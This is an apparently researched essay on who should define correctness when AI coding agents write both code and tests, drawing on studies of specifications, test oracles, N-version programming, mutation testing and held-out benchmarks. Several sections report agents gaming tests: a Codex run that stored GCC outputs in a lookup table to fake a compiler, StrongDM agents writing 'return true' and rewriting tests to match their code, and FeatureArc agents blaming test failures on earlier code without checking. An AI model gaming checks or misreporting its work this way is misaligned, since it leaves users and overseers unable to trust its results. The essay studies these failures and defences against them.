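# Who should define correctness when AI agents write code and tests

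## What a correctness specification is and why its author matters

A correctness specification states what a program must and must not do. It can be a sentence in an email, a set of tests, a condition inside the code or a formula in logic. Programmers have always worked from some kind of specification, usually an incomplete one, and filled the gaps by asking a colleague or guessing. The first AI coding tools, around 2021, changed this very little because they suggested a line or a small block at a time, and a developer looked at each suggestion before accepting it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) contrasts that period with the present, when coding agents build whole features. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits files, runs programs and tests, and revises its work with little supervision. It can write both a program and its tests, but somebody still has to decide what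 the tests should check, and software engineers disagree about who that should be.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent, Codex, works. The software around the language model, called the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools and sends all of it to the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list a directory or run tests. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the earlier text and queries the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model produces a message with no tool call, typically a note that the work is finished.

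ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* illustrates the agent's loop with a request to fix a bug in a login module. The agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see which fail, edits the code, runs the tests again, fixes a style error and runs the tests one last time. The tests in that example already existed, but an agent can also write new ones in the same loop and then revise the code until they pass, or revise the tests until the code passes. No step in the loop compares the result with what the user had in mind, so the tests serve as a substitute for that comparison.

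### One request, two programs

Lahiri shows the difficulty with a short request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], the request could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or removing every copy of any number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4].

Both readings of the request are reasonable. Suppose the numbers identify customers, with one entry per order. Someone who wants to send each customer one letter needs [1,2,3,4], while someone looking for customers who ordered exactly once needs [1,3,4]. Only the person asking can say which they meant. Given only the request, a typical language model writes a one-line Python function that keeps one copy of each number. The function runs and looks right, but it gives the wrong result for anyone who wanted only the numbers that appear once.

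Written as tests, the two readings are:

```python
# Keep one copy of each number
assert remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 2, 3, 4]

# Drop every number that occurs more than once
assert remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 3, 4]
```

No program can pass both. The readings also translate into assertions, which are conditions that must be true whenever the program reaches them. Here `numbers` is the input, `result` is the output, and `<=` between two sets means that the second contains the first. The second pair is equivalent to two assertions that Lahiri gives:

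```python
# Keep one copy of each number
assert set(result) == set(numbers)
assert len(result) == len(set(result))

# Drop every number that occurs more than once
once = {n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1}
assert set(result) <= once
assert once <= set(result)
```

The first pair requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, without duplicates. Lahiri's pair requires the output to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input, and no others. Unlike the tests, these lines apply to any list.

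### What each form can check

The request "remove duplicates" is a specification in prose. People can read prose, and so can a language model to some extent, but no machine can run it against a program and return a pass or a fail. Lahiri makes this complaint about GitHub Spec Kit, a toolkit that organises an agent's work around written requirements, saying that the requirements help people trace what was asked for but remain uncheckable. Either prose or a test can express an acceptance criterion, which is a condition that finished work must meet before the person who asked for it accepts it, such as "no customer gets two letters".

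An example test checks one input against one expected output. A test suite covers only the inputs somebody thought to write down, so a program can pass it and fail on every other input. A function that always returns [1,3,4] passes the second test above. This is a small instance of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. The usual precaution is a set of held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which somebody else runs on its finished work.

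Assertions cover more cases because they are checked on every run, including when customers are using the software. However, they take some computing time and catch an error only after it has happened. An invariant is a similar condition that must hold at every point in a program's operation. In banking software, for example, no transfer should change the total of all balances. Engineers can also check such conditions before release with property-based testing, in which a tool generates thousands of random inputs and tests the same condition on each. *The Specification Spectrum* (Livshits, 2026) recommends property-based testing over example tests because, if the developer and the model both forget to consider an empty list, the example tests will pass anyway.

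A formal specification is a specification in a logical language, against which a machine can check a proof that the program complies. Write count(x, L) for the number of times x occurs in the list L, and f for the program. The keep-one-copy reading then says:

for every list n and every number x, count(x, f(n)) = 1 if count(x, n) ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

Under the other reading, the specification has = instead of ≥, so the dispute over what the customer wanted comes down to one character. A proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests can do, but we could write a program for either specification and prove it correct. Livshits points out that formal methods shift the burden of precision onto the specification without removing it. He adds that for a messy real application, writing the formal specification is often harder than writing the application.

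### Where the right answer comes from

Every test needs a way to decide whether the program's output for a given input is right. Testers call this the test oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), trace to work by William Howden in 1978. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function correctly returns "false", because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, but whoever wrote the test had to get that rule from somewhere. The leap-year rule is easy to find, but for most programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. This is the test oracle problem. Researchers have spent decades automating the choice of inputs, but Barr and colleagues found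 the problem of determining expected outputs much less well solved. They write that when documents and tools can't supply this information, the final source is a human.

A tester can partly work around this by comparing two related runs without knowing the correct output of either. For example, running a function that removes duplicates on its own output should change nothing. This check will catch some broken programs, but it cannot distinguish between the two readings because both satisfy it.

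Mughal and Bilal argue that the question to ask about any oracle is what one would cite to defend its verdict. If somebody copied the test's expected value, [1,2,3,4], from the program's current output, the test will catch later changes but not a mistake already in the program. If a language model supplied the value without any written requirement, it rests on the model's training. If the customer supplied it, it rests on what the customer wants. The author of a specification matters mainly because the line of code is identical in each case, so readers cannot tell from the text how much to trust it.

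"The customer" may also be several people. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has a single true oracle, since engineers and users can disagree about the right behaviour. For practical purposes, it lets the author of each proposed code change decide. This convention is workable, but it leaves the decision to whoever submits the code, and the paper allows for that author being a machine.

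Engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks that a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes what people want. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* frames verification of a finished product as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" If the customer wanted [1,3,4], but the test expects [1,2,3,4] and the program returns [1,2,3,4], verification succeeds and validation fails. An agent that runs its own tests is only doing verification, however many times it runs them.

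### Weak, over-strict and faithful specifications

A specification can be wrong in two directions. A weak specification accepts some wrong programs, and an over-strict one rejects some right programs.

Weaknesses in a specification are easy to miss, even in published examples. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], Lahiri's two assertions accept [1,3,4], as they should, but they also accept [1,1,3,4] and [4,3,1]. Livshits's sample property for a sorting function requires only that each element of the output be no larger than the next, so a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Although neither author was trying to write a complete specification, both are experts and their examples are only a few lines long.

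One way to repair Lahiri's pair is to replace it with a single line:

```python
assert result == [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

The new line fixes the order and rules out the extra copy. It is itself a slow program for the same task. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) recommends this technique of writing an inefficient but obviously correct program and proving that the fast one matches it. But if the person asking does not care about order, the new line is too strict, because it rejects a program that returns [4,3,1]. The example tests above have the same fault, and they are also too weak on every list they don't include. So whether a specification is too loose or too strict depends on what the person asking wants, which cannot be determined from the code alone.

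A faithful specification accepts exactly the behaviour that was asked for. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that write formal specifications, uses the word in this sense. Older literature more often uses "sound" and "complete", but inconsistently. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Lahiri reverses the terms, calling a specification sound if it does not reject valid programs, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. It is clearer to call a specification "weak" if it accepts wrong behaviour and "over-strict" if it rejects right behaviour.

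### Five jobs

"Defining correctness" sounds like one task. It contains at least five, and the customer list shows where they come apart.

1. Deciding what is wanted. Somebody settles whether a customer with two orders belongs on the list.
2. Turning the decision into a check. Somebody writes the test, the assertion or the formula. Small decisions slip in at this point that nobody made earlier, such as whether order matters.
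3. Approving the check. Somebody compares it with the decision and agrees that they match. A manager who cannot read Python can sign off the assertions above, but the signature is worth little.
4. Changing the check later. Requirements move, and tests turn out to be mistaken. Somebody needs the power to edit them.
5. Answering for the result. When the wrong customers get the letter, somebody has to explain it, put it right and perhaps pay.

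A hobbyist who writes a script for private use does all five jobs. In a company, a marketing manager might decide, an agent might write the tests, an engineer might approve them, and the company would answer to its customers. Sometimes nobody does one of the jobs, as when an agent's tests take effect without anyone approving them.

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) make some of the same distinctions in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*. For each test, they ask who proposes the input, who determines the expected output and what validates that expectation, because the label "LLM-generated test" doesn't separate these roles. They also track who may do the fourth job, editing a test, which matters because an agent can make a failing test pass by editing it. If the agent's program returns [1,2,3,4] and the test expects [1,3,4], the agent can fix the program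 or change the expected value. Liang and colleagues point out that a pass after such an edit can mean that the specification improved or that it got weaker. To know which, somebody has to see what changed and why, and whether independent evidence still supports the original requirement.

A team can divide the five jobs among different parties in many ways. The following sections cover real attempts to do this. For each one, the useful facts are who decided what was wanted, who turned that into a check, who approved the check, who could change it and who was responsible for the result.

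The dispute is mostly about the first three jobs. Some want people to write the specification. De Moura, one of the designers of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, expects specification to become the core of an engineer's work. He wants a definition of "correct" that does not depend on the AI that wrote the code, though he is happy for a user and an AI to write a simple model together. Others want agents to draft the specification and people to approve it. Lahiri takes this position because formal specifications are mostly missing today and models can now help produce them. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) similarly has reviewers audit the specification instead of reading every line of generated code. In Spec Kit, as *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes it, the agent drafts the specification from a high-level description and the developer reviews it. Still others leave both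 drafting and approval to agents. In what Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding", developers say what they want in ordinary language and accept the code with little or no review, so the agent probably wrote any tests too. The camps disagree about how much protection is lost when a person reads a specification instead of writing it, and how much more is lost when nobody reads it.

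## One agent writes both the code and its tests

In Atlassian's April 2026 post *What We're Building*, an engineer describes building a system called Fireworks in four weeks without writing any code by hand. Fireworks starts isolated virtual machines on a cluster of servers so that Atlassian's AI agents can run programs safely. The engineer used Rovo Dev, Atlassian's coding agent, and kept three sessions going at once on different branches of the code.

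The engineer regularly prompts the agent to write end-to-end tests, deploy the system and keep fixing problems until it works. An end-to-end test uses the whole system from outside, for example by submitting a job and checking that a machine starts. The agent deploys its code to a private part of a real cluster, runs the tests, then edits and redeploys until they pass. It opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the shared code, and deals with any failures in the automatic build. A second agent, instructed to be adversarial, reviews the change. Merged code goes to an internal environment without waiting for peer review or a passing build. It reaches production through canary releases, which try a new version on a small part of the system first.

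The engineer trusts the result mainly because of the agent's own tests, saying "The test suite is the primary proof that things work." Running the code on a real cluster also exposes faults that tests of single functions miss, and access controls and gradual releases limit the damage from faults that get through. To verify something personally, the engineer checks outputs without reading the code. They submit a job, see whether it starts in 100 milliseconds and confirm that the network rules block what they should. Waiting hours for a colleague's review would leave the agents idle. The engineer advises anyone who reads any of the code to read the tests.

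The engineer decided what the software should do, prompt by prompt, and the agent turned those decisions into tests. Other agents and the build system did most of the approving, and people looked at some changes. The agent could apparently rewrite its tests as it went, since the post mentions no rule against it. Atlassian is responsible for the result. The post is good evidence that a team can work this way, but because it gives no count of defects, it is weak evidence of how often the software is wrong.

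Some of these checks don't depend on the agent's understanding. The virtual machine either starts or it doesn't, and a person supplied the figure of 100 milliseconds. But the agent can get other requirements wrong without anything breaking. For instance, somebody has to decide which network addresses a job must not reach, and a cluster will still run with the wrong list.

### A refund rule

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent, "Refunds over $100 need a manager's approval." The owner means the total refunded on an order, because otherwise a customer could collect $120 in two instalments. The agent takes the rule to cover each refund separately. The shop's software passes the function two numbers, the new refund and the amount already refunded on the order, and the agent writes:

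```python
def needs_manager(amount, already_refunded):
    return amount > 100

assert not needs_manager(100, already_refunded=0)
assert needs_manager(101, already_refunded=0)
assert not needs_manager(60, already_refunded=60)
```

All three tests pass, and they are decent tests. The first two check both sides of the limit, and the third tries a second refund on the same order, as a careful tester would. But the agent took the third test's expected value from the same misreading that produced the code, so a pass shows only that the code and the tests agree. Property-based testing wouldn't help if the agent also wrote the condition that the outputs must meet.

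The function the owner wanted returns `already_refunded + amount > 100`, which passes the first two tests and fails the third. An engineer who later corrects the code will therefore have to work out whether the new code or the old test is wrong. The owner could have caught the error by reading the third test, which is the best argument for the Atlassian engineer's advice.

### Whether a second author helps

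An obvious remedy is to have a different agent write the tests. Engineers debated a similar idea in the 1970s and 1980s called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the finished versions vote on each answer. Some proponents also wanted to test programs by running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever the versions agreed. A second agent's test works the same way, because its expected value is a second attempt at the answer. It doesn't help much unless the two agents rarely make the same mistake.

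*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work, each wrote a program that took simulated radar readings and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. It then ran on a million more, and its answers were checked against those of a heavily tested 28th program.

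If the versions fail independently, and version i fails on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, then the chance that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If the versions failed independently, the expected number of inputs on which two or more fail together would be 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁), where P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts that number at about 127. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed at once. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave right answers on more than 99.9% of the tests, but about half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of them.

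The experiment covered a single problem, small programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The results may also not apply to the refund example, where the trouble begins with an unclear sentence. Knight and Leveson blamed the shared faults on gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification.

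In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models from several companies. They gave each model the original specification and asked for a version in each of three programming languages.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that passed the 200 screening tests | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
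| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number to expect if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |

The agents did better than the students but still failed together far too often. Many made the same mistake on two of the launch conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Other shared failures came from the specification, which didn't make clear how to compare certain angles.

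Switching to a different agent reduced the overlap in failures only slightly. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agents. Voting still helped, because it removed errors that one agent made alone, though not those that several agents shared. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, compared with 131 for a voting group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times.

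Outside programming, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, which is a reason to choose the second agent from a different company. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so better models may not solve the problem. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from writing a pull request, though, and most of these models are now old.

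*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) describes experiments closer to the refund case, in which models reviewed short functions with planted bugs without being told what the code was supposed to do. Each of three experiments used five functions with one bug each, and each model reviewed every function five times. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a loop that stops one step early, but did worse when the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular industry. In all five reviews, it missed the bug in a function that interpolated interest rates by a method the bond market doesn't use.

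The third experiment added reviewers from OpenAI, Google and Amazon, the last running on a Claude model. One function had swapped the minimum fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude described the swapped figures as the official ones in every review, and the OpenAI and Amazon reviewers also missed the bug, but Google's Gemini caught it every time. All four missed a violation of a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. Tests prepared in advance caught all the bugs, but the person preparing them knew where the bugs were, so that comparison proves little. Zietsman calls the results directional, which seems right for fifteen functions, and they concern agents reviewing code rather than writing tests. They suggest that a different model helps when it happens to have the missing fact, but no model has a rule that exists only in a shop owner's head. A second agent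 would probably misread "refunds over $100" in the same way, because the wrong reading is the most natural one.

### What agents' tests look like

Agents write a lot of tests. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) that developers and agents made in 2025 across 2,168 projects. Agents added or changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for developers. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the developers' commits.

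A mock is a stand-in for something the program depends on. A test of the shop's refund page might replace the bank's payment service with a mock that always returns "refunded", so that the test runs in milliseconds and no money moves. But whoever writes the mock decides how the bank behaves in the test, so an agent can write the same mistake into the code, the test and the mock. If all three wrongly have the bank rejecting a second refund on the same order, the test will pass and the error will appear only when a real customer requests a second refund. Atlassian's practice of testing on a real cluster avoids much of this risk.

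Many good tests need mocks, so the 36% doesn't show that agents write bad tests. Hora and Robbes searched for new names in the code containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and counted a commit that added one the same as a commit that added fifty. They didn't measure whether the tests caught bugs. Agents may also do different kinds of work than people do, and the study counted an agent's commit as human if the agent left no signature. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a comparison covering more than 200,000 files, found that agents' assertions were about as strong as people's and that agents tried awkward inputs such as zero and null more often, but that their tests were more likely to pass on one run and fail on the next.

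### Where the expected values come from

*Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) covers 20 systems that generate expected results, and 75% of them show the language model the program under test. If the program is wrong, the model may record the program's wrong behavior as the expected result.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past pull requests from three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and treated the merged version of each as correct. They then introduced small faults into the merged versions, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, received the old code and the faulty new code, wrote a test for the change, and had up to six rounds to get the test to pass.

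Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the resulting tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, as the third refund test did. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and exposed the fault. The rest gave the same result on both versions. In one case, the fault inverted a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call produced an error, and the model wrote a test requiring that error. When the researchers carried the faults and tests forward through later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that had passed only on the faulty code still did so at the end.

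The method makes these figures somewhat worse than they would be in everyday practice, since the model wasn't told what the change was for and its instructions favoured tests that pass. But the model probably had the skill to catch these faults. Before this step, Charoosaei and colleagues had shown a language model the correct and faulty versions together and kept only the faults that its tests caught.

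*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) supports this explanation. When models were given business requirements without any source code, the expected results in their tests matched the requirements better than they matched the program. Letting tests fail also helps. Most generators treat a failing test as broken and repair it until it passes, but TestAgent, the system in *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026), keeps failing tests that appear to have found real bugs. Two of its developers examined 167 of these tests and confirmed that 154 had. Model-written tests can therefore find faults in existing code, although this figure doesn't measure how many faults they missed.

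The best evidence suggests that current agents do not do much better, even with written requirements. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to build 73 software features in stages, with a written specification for each stage, and judged the work with held-out tests. The agent's own last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the held-out tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of the stages where the agent's last run had failed. For the strongest agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, the two figures were 68.6% and 68.1%, so its own test results were almost no help in predicting whether its code would pass the held-out tests.

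Wang and colleagues examined 239 stages in which the agent had tested every requirement and passed all its own tests but still failed the held-out tests. They excluded stages that built on an earlier failure. Faulty logic or a misreading of the specification caused the failure in 54.4% of the stages. To check whether the held-out tests required behavior nobody had asked for, one of the researchers traced the first missed expectation in 60 stages. The specifications stated it outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14. Tencent ran the study and one of the ten models was its own, but that gives it no evident reason to make agents' tests look uninformative.

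A misreading also does more harm the longer it stays in the code. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, agents did not notice the earlier error. In 321 of the 367 stages where an agent's last test failed, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It had checked this by running the test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

### Breaking the code on purpose

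The main reply to doubts about agent-written tests is mutation testing, which measures whether the tests fail when the code changes. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, altering a number or making a function always return the same value. It then runs the tests on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the mutant is "killed". If they all pass, the mutant survives, which means the tests didn't detect the change. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

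The refund tests do well by this measure:

| Mutant | Result |
|---|---|
| `return amount >= 100` | The first test fails |
| `return amount > 101` | The second test fails |
| `return True` | The first test fails |
| `return False` | The second test fails |

Without the first test, `amount >= 100` would survive, revealing a real gap, because no test would check a refund of exactly $100. Some survivors are harmless. If the shop deals only in whole dollars, `amount >= 101` behaves the same as the original, so no test can kill it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant. No general method can identify all equivalent mutants, so somebody has to review the survivors or accept a score that is a little too low.

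Mutation testing is good at exposing tests that check little. A test that runs the code but checks nothing kills almost no mutants, however much code it covers, and mutants tend to survive when a mock replaces the code under test. Tests written by people have many gaps too. In the projects that Charoosaei and colleagues studied, the existing tests killed 59% of the mutants in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas. Agents can help close these gaps. At Meta, Harman and others have had a language model write mutants for particular concerns and then write tests to kill them.

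For bug fixes, there is a similar but simpler check. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) describes the fail-to-pass criterion, under which a new test must fail on the buggy code and pass on the developer's fix. The buggy code then serves as a mutant whose bug is real and doesn't have to be introduced deliberately.

Mutation testing can't find the mistake in the refund function, however, because it judges the tests against the current program. A high score means that the tests detect changes to the program's present behaviour, whether or not anyone wanted that behaviour. Suppose the tool produced the mutant `already_refunded + amount > 100`, which is the function the owner asked for. The third test would fail on it, so the tool would count the correct program as a killed mutant and raise the agent's score. Without the third test, the same mutant would survive, and someone reviewing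 the survivors might ask whether a second $60 refund needs a manager, which only the owner could answer.

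## Agents work towards tests that people wrote

If the shop owner had written the refund tests, the agent's misreading would have made them fail. A team can have people write the tests first, then let the agent work until its code passes. The agent can still write code that fits those tests and little else, which is why a team would add held-out tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far software built towards visible tests falls short on hidden ones. Its 30 systems programming tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent gets a prose specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. The hidden tests, 93 on average, combine those features as a real user would.

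The researchers' reference program passes both suites for every task. This shows that the two suites don't contradict each other, but not that every correct program would pass them.

### Measuring the gap

One task is to build a database that answers queries in the language SQL. The visible tests check separately that the database can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might need all three at once, as in this query for departments with more than ten employees:

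```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments
  ON employees.department_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

Zhao and colleagues subtract the share of held-out tests that a program passes from the share of visible tests that it passes:

Δ = s(visible) − s(held-out)

One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share information. After a join, the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had added. The gap is a rough figure because this task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points.

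The researchers ran three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. An outer program prompted the agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code to develop further, using one of three search strategies. Linear keeps improving a single version. Autoresearch does the same but retains the best version so far. AIDE grows a tree of versions and expands whichever scores highest on the visible tests.

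Visible scores were close to the maximum for every agent by the end, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap between the two was 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. Codex got its best held-out score with AIDE, but OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Models that did better on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had one.

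The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. (In the abstract, the figure is 28 points, with no note that it describes the worst runs.) The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where at least one program passed every visible test but failed every held-out test.

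That trend is a poor guide to any single run, because length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Longer tasks also had far fewer visible tests per line of code. Short tasks averaged 53 tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or one per 96 lines, while long tasks averaged 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or one per 840. Some of the growth in the gap may therefore come from thinner testing rather than from agents working differently on long tasks.

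Zhao and colleagues tried adding more visible tests that combine features on several tasks. The average gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but for a C compiler it rose by 25 points, and for several other tasks it barely changed. Their explanation is that extra tests help when an agent could have done the work but had no signal to do it, and don't help when the combinations are hard to get right.

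### The compiler that couldn't compile

A C compiler translates C programs into instructions that a computer can run. In one AIDE run, Codex found a way to pass the visible tests without writing a real compiler. It ran the test programs through GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computes a fingerprint of the program it receives, looks it up in the table and produces code that prints the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

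Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE chose the table instead because it selects versions by their score on the visible tests. The selection rule is therefore partly responsible for the result, since it would have led AIDE to choose the table regardless of how the agent came to write it.

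All four researchers work at Weco AI, and three of them co-wrote the paper that introduced AIDE, so they have an interest in how it fares in the comparison of search strategies. That interest doesn't seem to have biased the results, since AIDE comes out ahead for one agent and behind for another, and the worst example they report comes from AIDE.

### Gaming a test and failing to generalise

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking and treat a gap of zero as a sign that none occurred. The lookup table is certainly reward hacking, because it scores well on tests of a compiler without compiling anything. The SQL database is harder to describe that way, because an honest programmer in a hurry could have produced it. Its agent wrote working code for each feature, which is what the visible tests were meant to measure, but failed to make the features work together. The program didn't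 generalise from the cases the agent had seen to the cases that mattered.

The paper half concedes this. It says that the SQL agent wasn't deliberately hacking, and when the researchers sorted the generated programs by type of failure, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Poorly connected features and missed edge cases were much more common. The headline measure puts all of these on one scale:

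| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database with disconnected features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C "compiler" that looks up answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

A small gap doesn't mean the software is good. The 7,900-line compiler has a smaller gap than Claude's C Compiler but passes about half as many held-out tests. Some C compilers in the study didn't work at all and had a gap of zero. Anyone choosing between two programs should look at the held-out score first.

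Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision, in a separate project. Its developers worked towards a different suite, the GCC "torture" tests, which contain over 900 valid C programs. Almost all of its gap comes from accepting invalid programs that a compiler should refuse, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but the model can't have gamed SpecBench's visible tests, because nobody developed the compiler against them. The simpler explanation is that the tests people chose left out a requirement. The compiler's held-out score may also be too high, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the torture suite.

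SpecBench can't distinguish gaming from poor design because its held-out tests differ from the visible ones in two ways: the agent hasn't seen them, and they combine features. Another hidden suite that tests single features on new inputs would distinguish most cases. The lookup table would fail it, and the SQL database would probably pass. Reading the code can also reveal gaming, at least when it is as blatant as a table of answers, but people rely on tests to avoid reading the code.

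Hiding tests defeats a lookup table, because an agent can't store answers to questions it hasn't seen, but it doesn't help an agent design a better database. Telling the agent to watch for cheating also seems unreliable. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers asked agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and counted a case as reward hacking if the program ran faster alone without speeding up the larger job it belonged to. Requiring the agent to review its own work after every apparent improvement lowered the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on this task, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of optimisation puzzles.

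The cause matters less to someone who is only deciding whether to accept the software. Held-out tests exposed the lookup table and the disconnected database, which the visible tests missed.

### Held-out scenarios at StrongDM

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can reach a company's servers and databases. In July 2025 its co-founder Justin McCarthy started a three-person team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan to see how far they could get without writing code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives two of the team's rules, which are that people must not write code or review it. StrongDM's *Factory* site describes the output as production code.

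The agents soon began cheating on tests. A function that must report whether a user has permission can pass a narrow test if it contains only `return true`, and McCarthy says the agents took this kind of shortcut. He also found that an agent could rewrite a test in the codebase to match its code. So the team began to write "scenarios", which each describe something a user wants to do from start to finish. McCarthy says the team "often" stores scenarios outside the codebase, like the data that machine learning researchers hold back to evaluate a model. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), Simon Willison, an independent developer who saw a demonstration in October 2025, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers.

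A language model judges the results. Much of StrongDM's new software itself contains AI agents, which can act differently each time, so a single pass or fail tells the team little. The team runs the scenarios many times and estimates what it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs

An average like this can hide a serious fault. Suppose the software runs through each of 50 scenarios 20 times. If 49 scenarios always succeed and one always fails, satisfaction is 980 ÷ 1,000, or 98%, even if the failing scenario is the one in which a dismissed employee tries to open the payroll database. The team may well apply a stricter standard in practice, since in StrongDM's *The Principles* the agents continue until the scenarios pass and keep passing.

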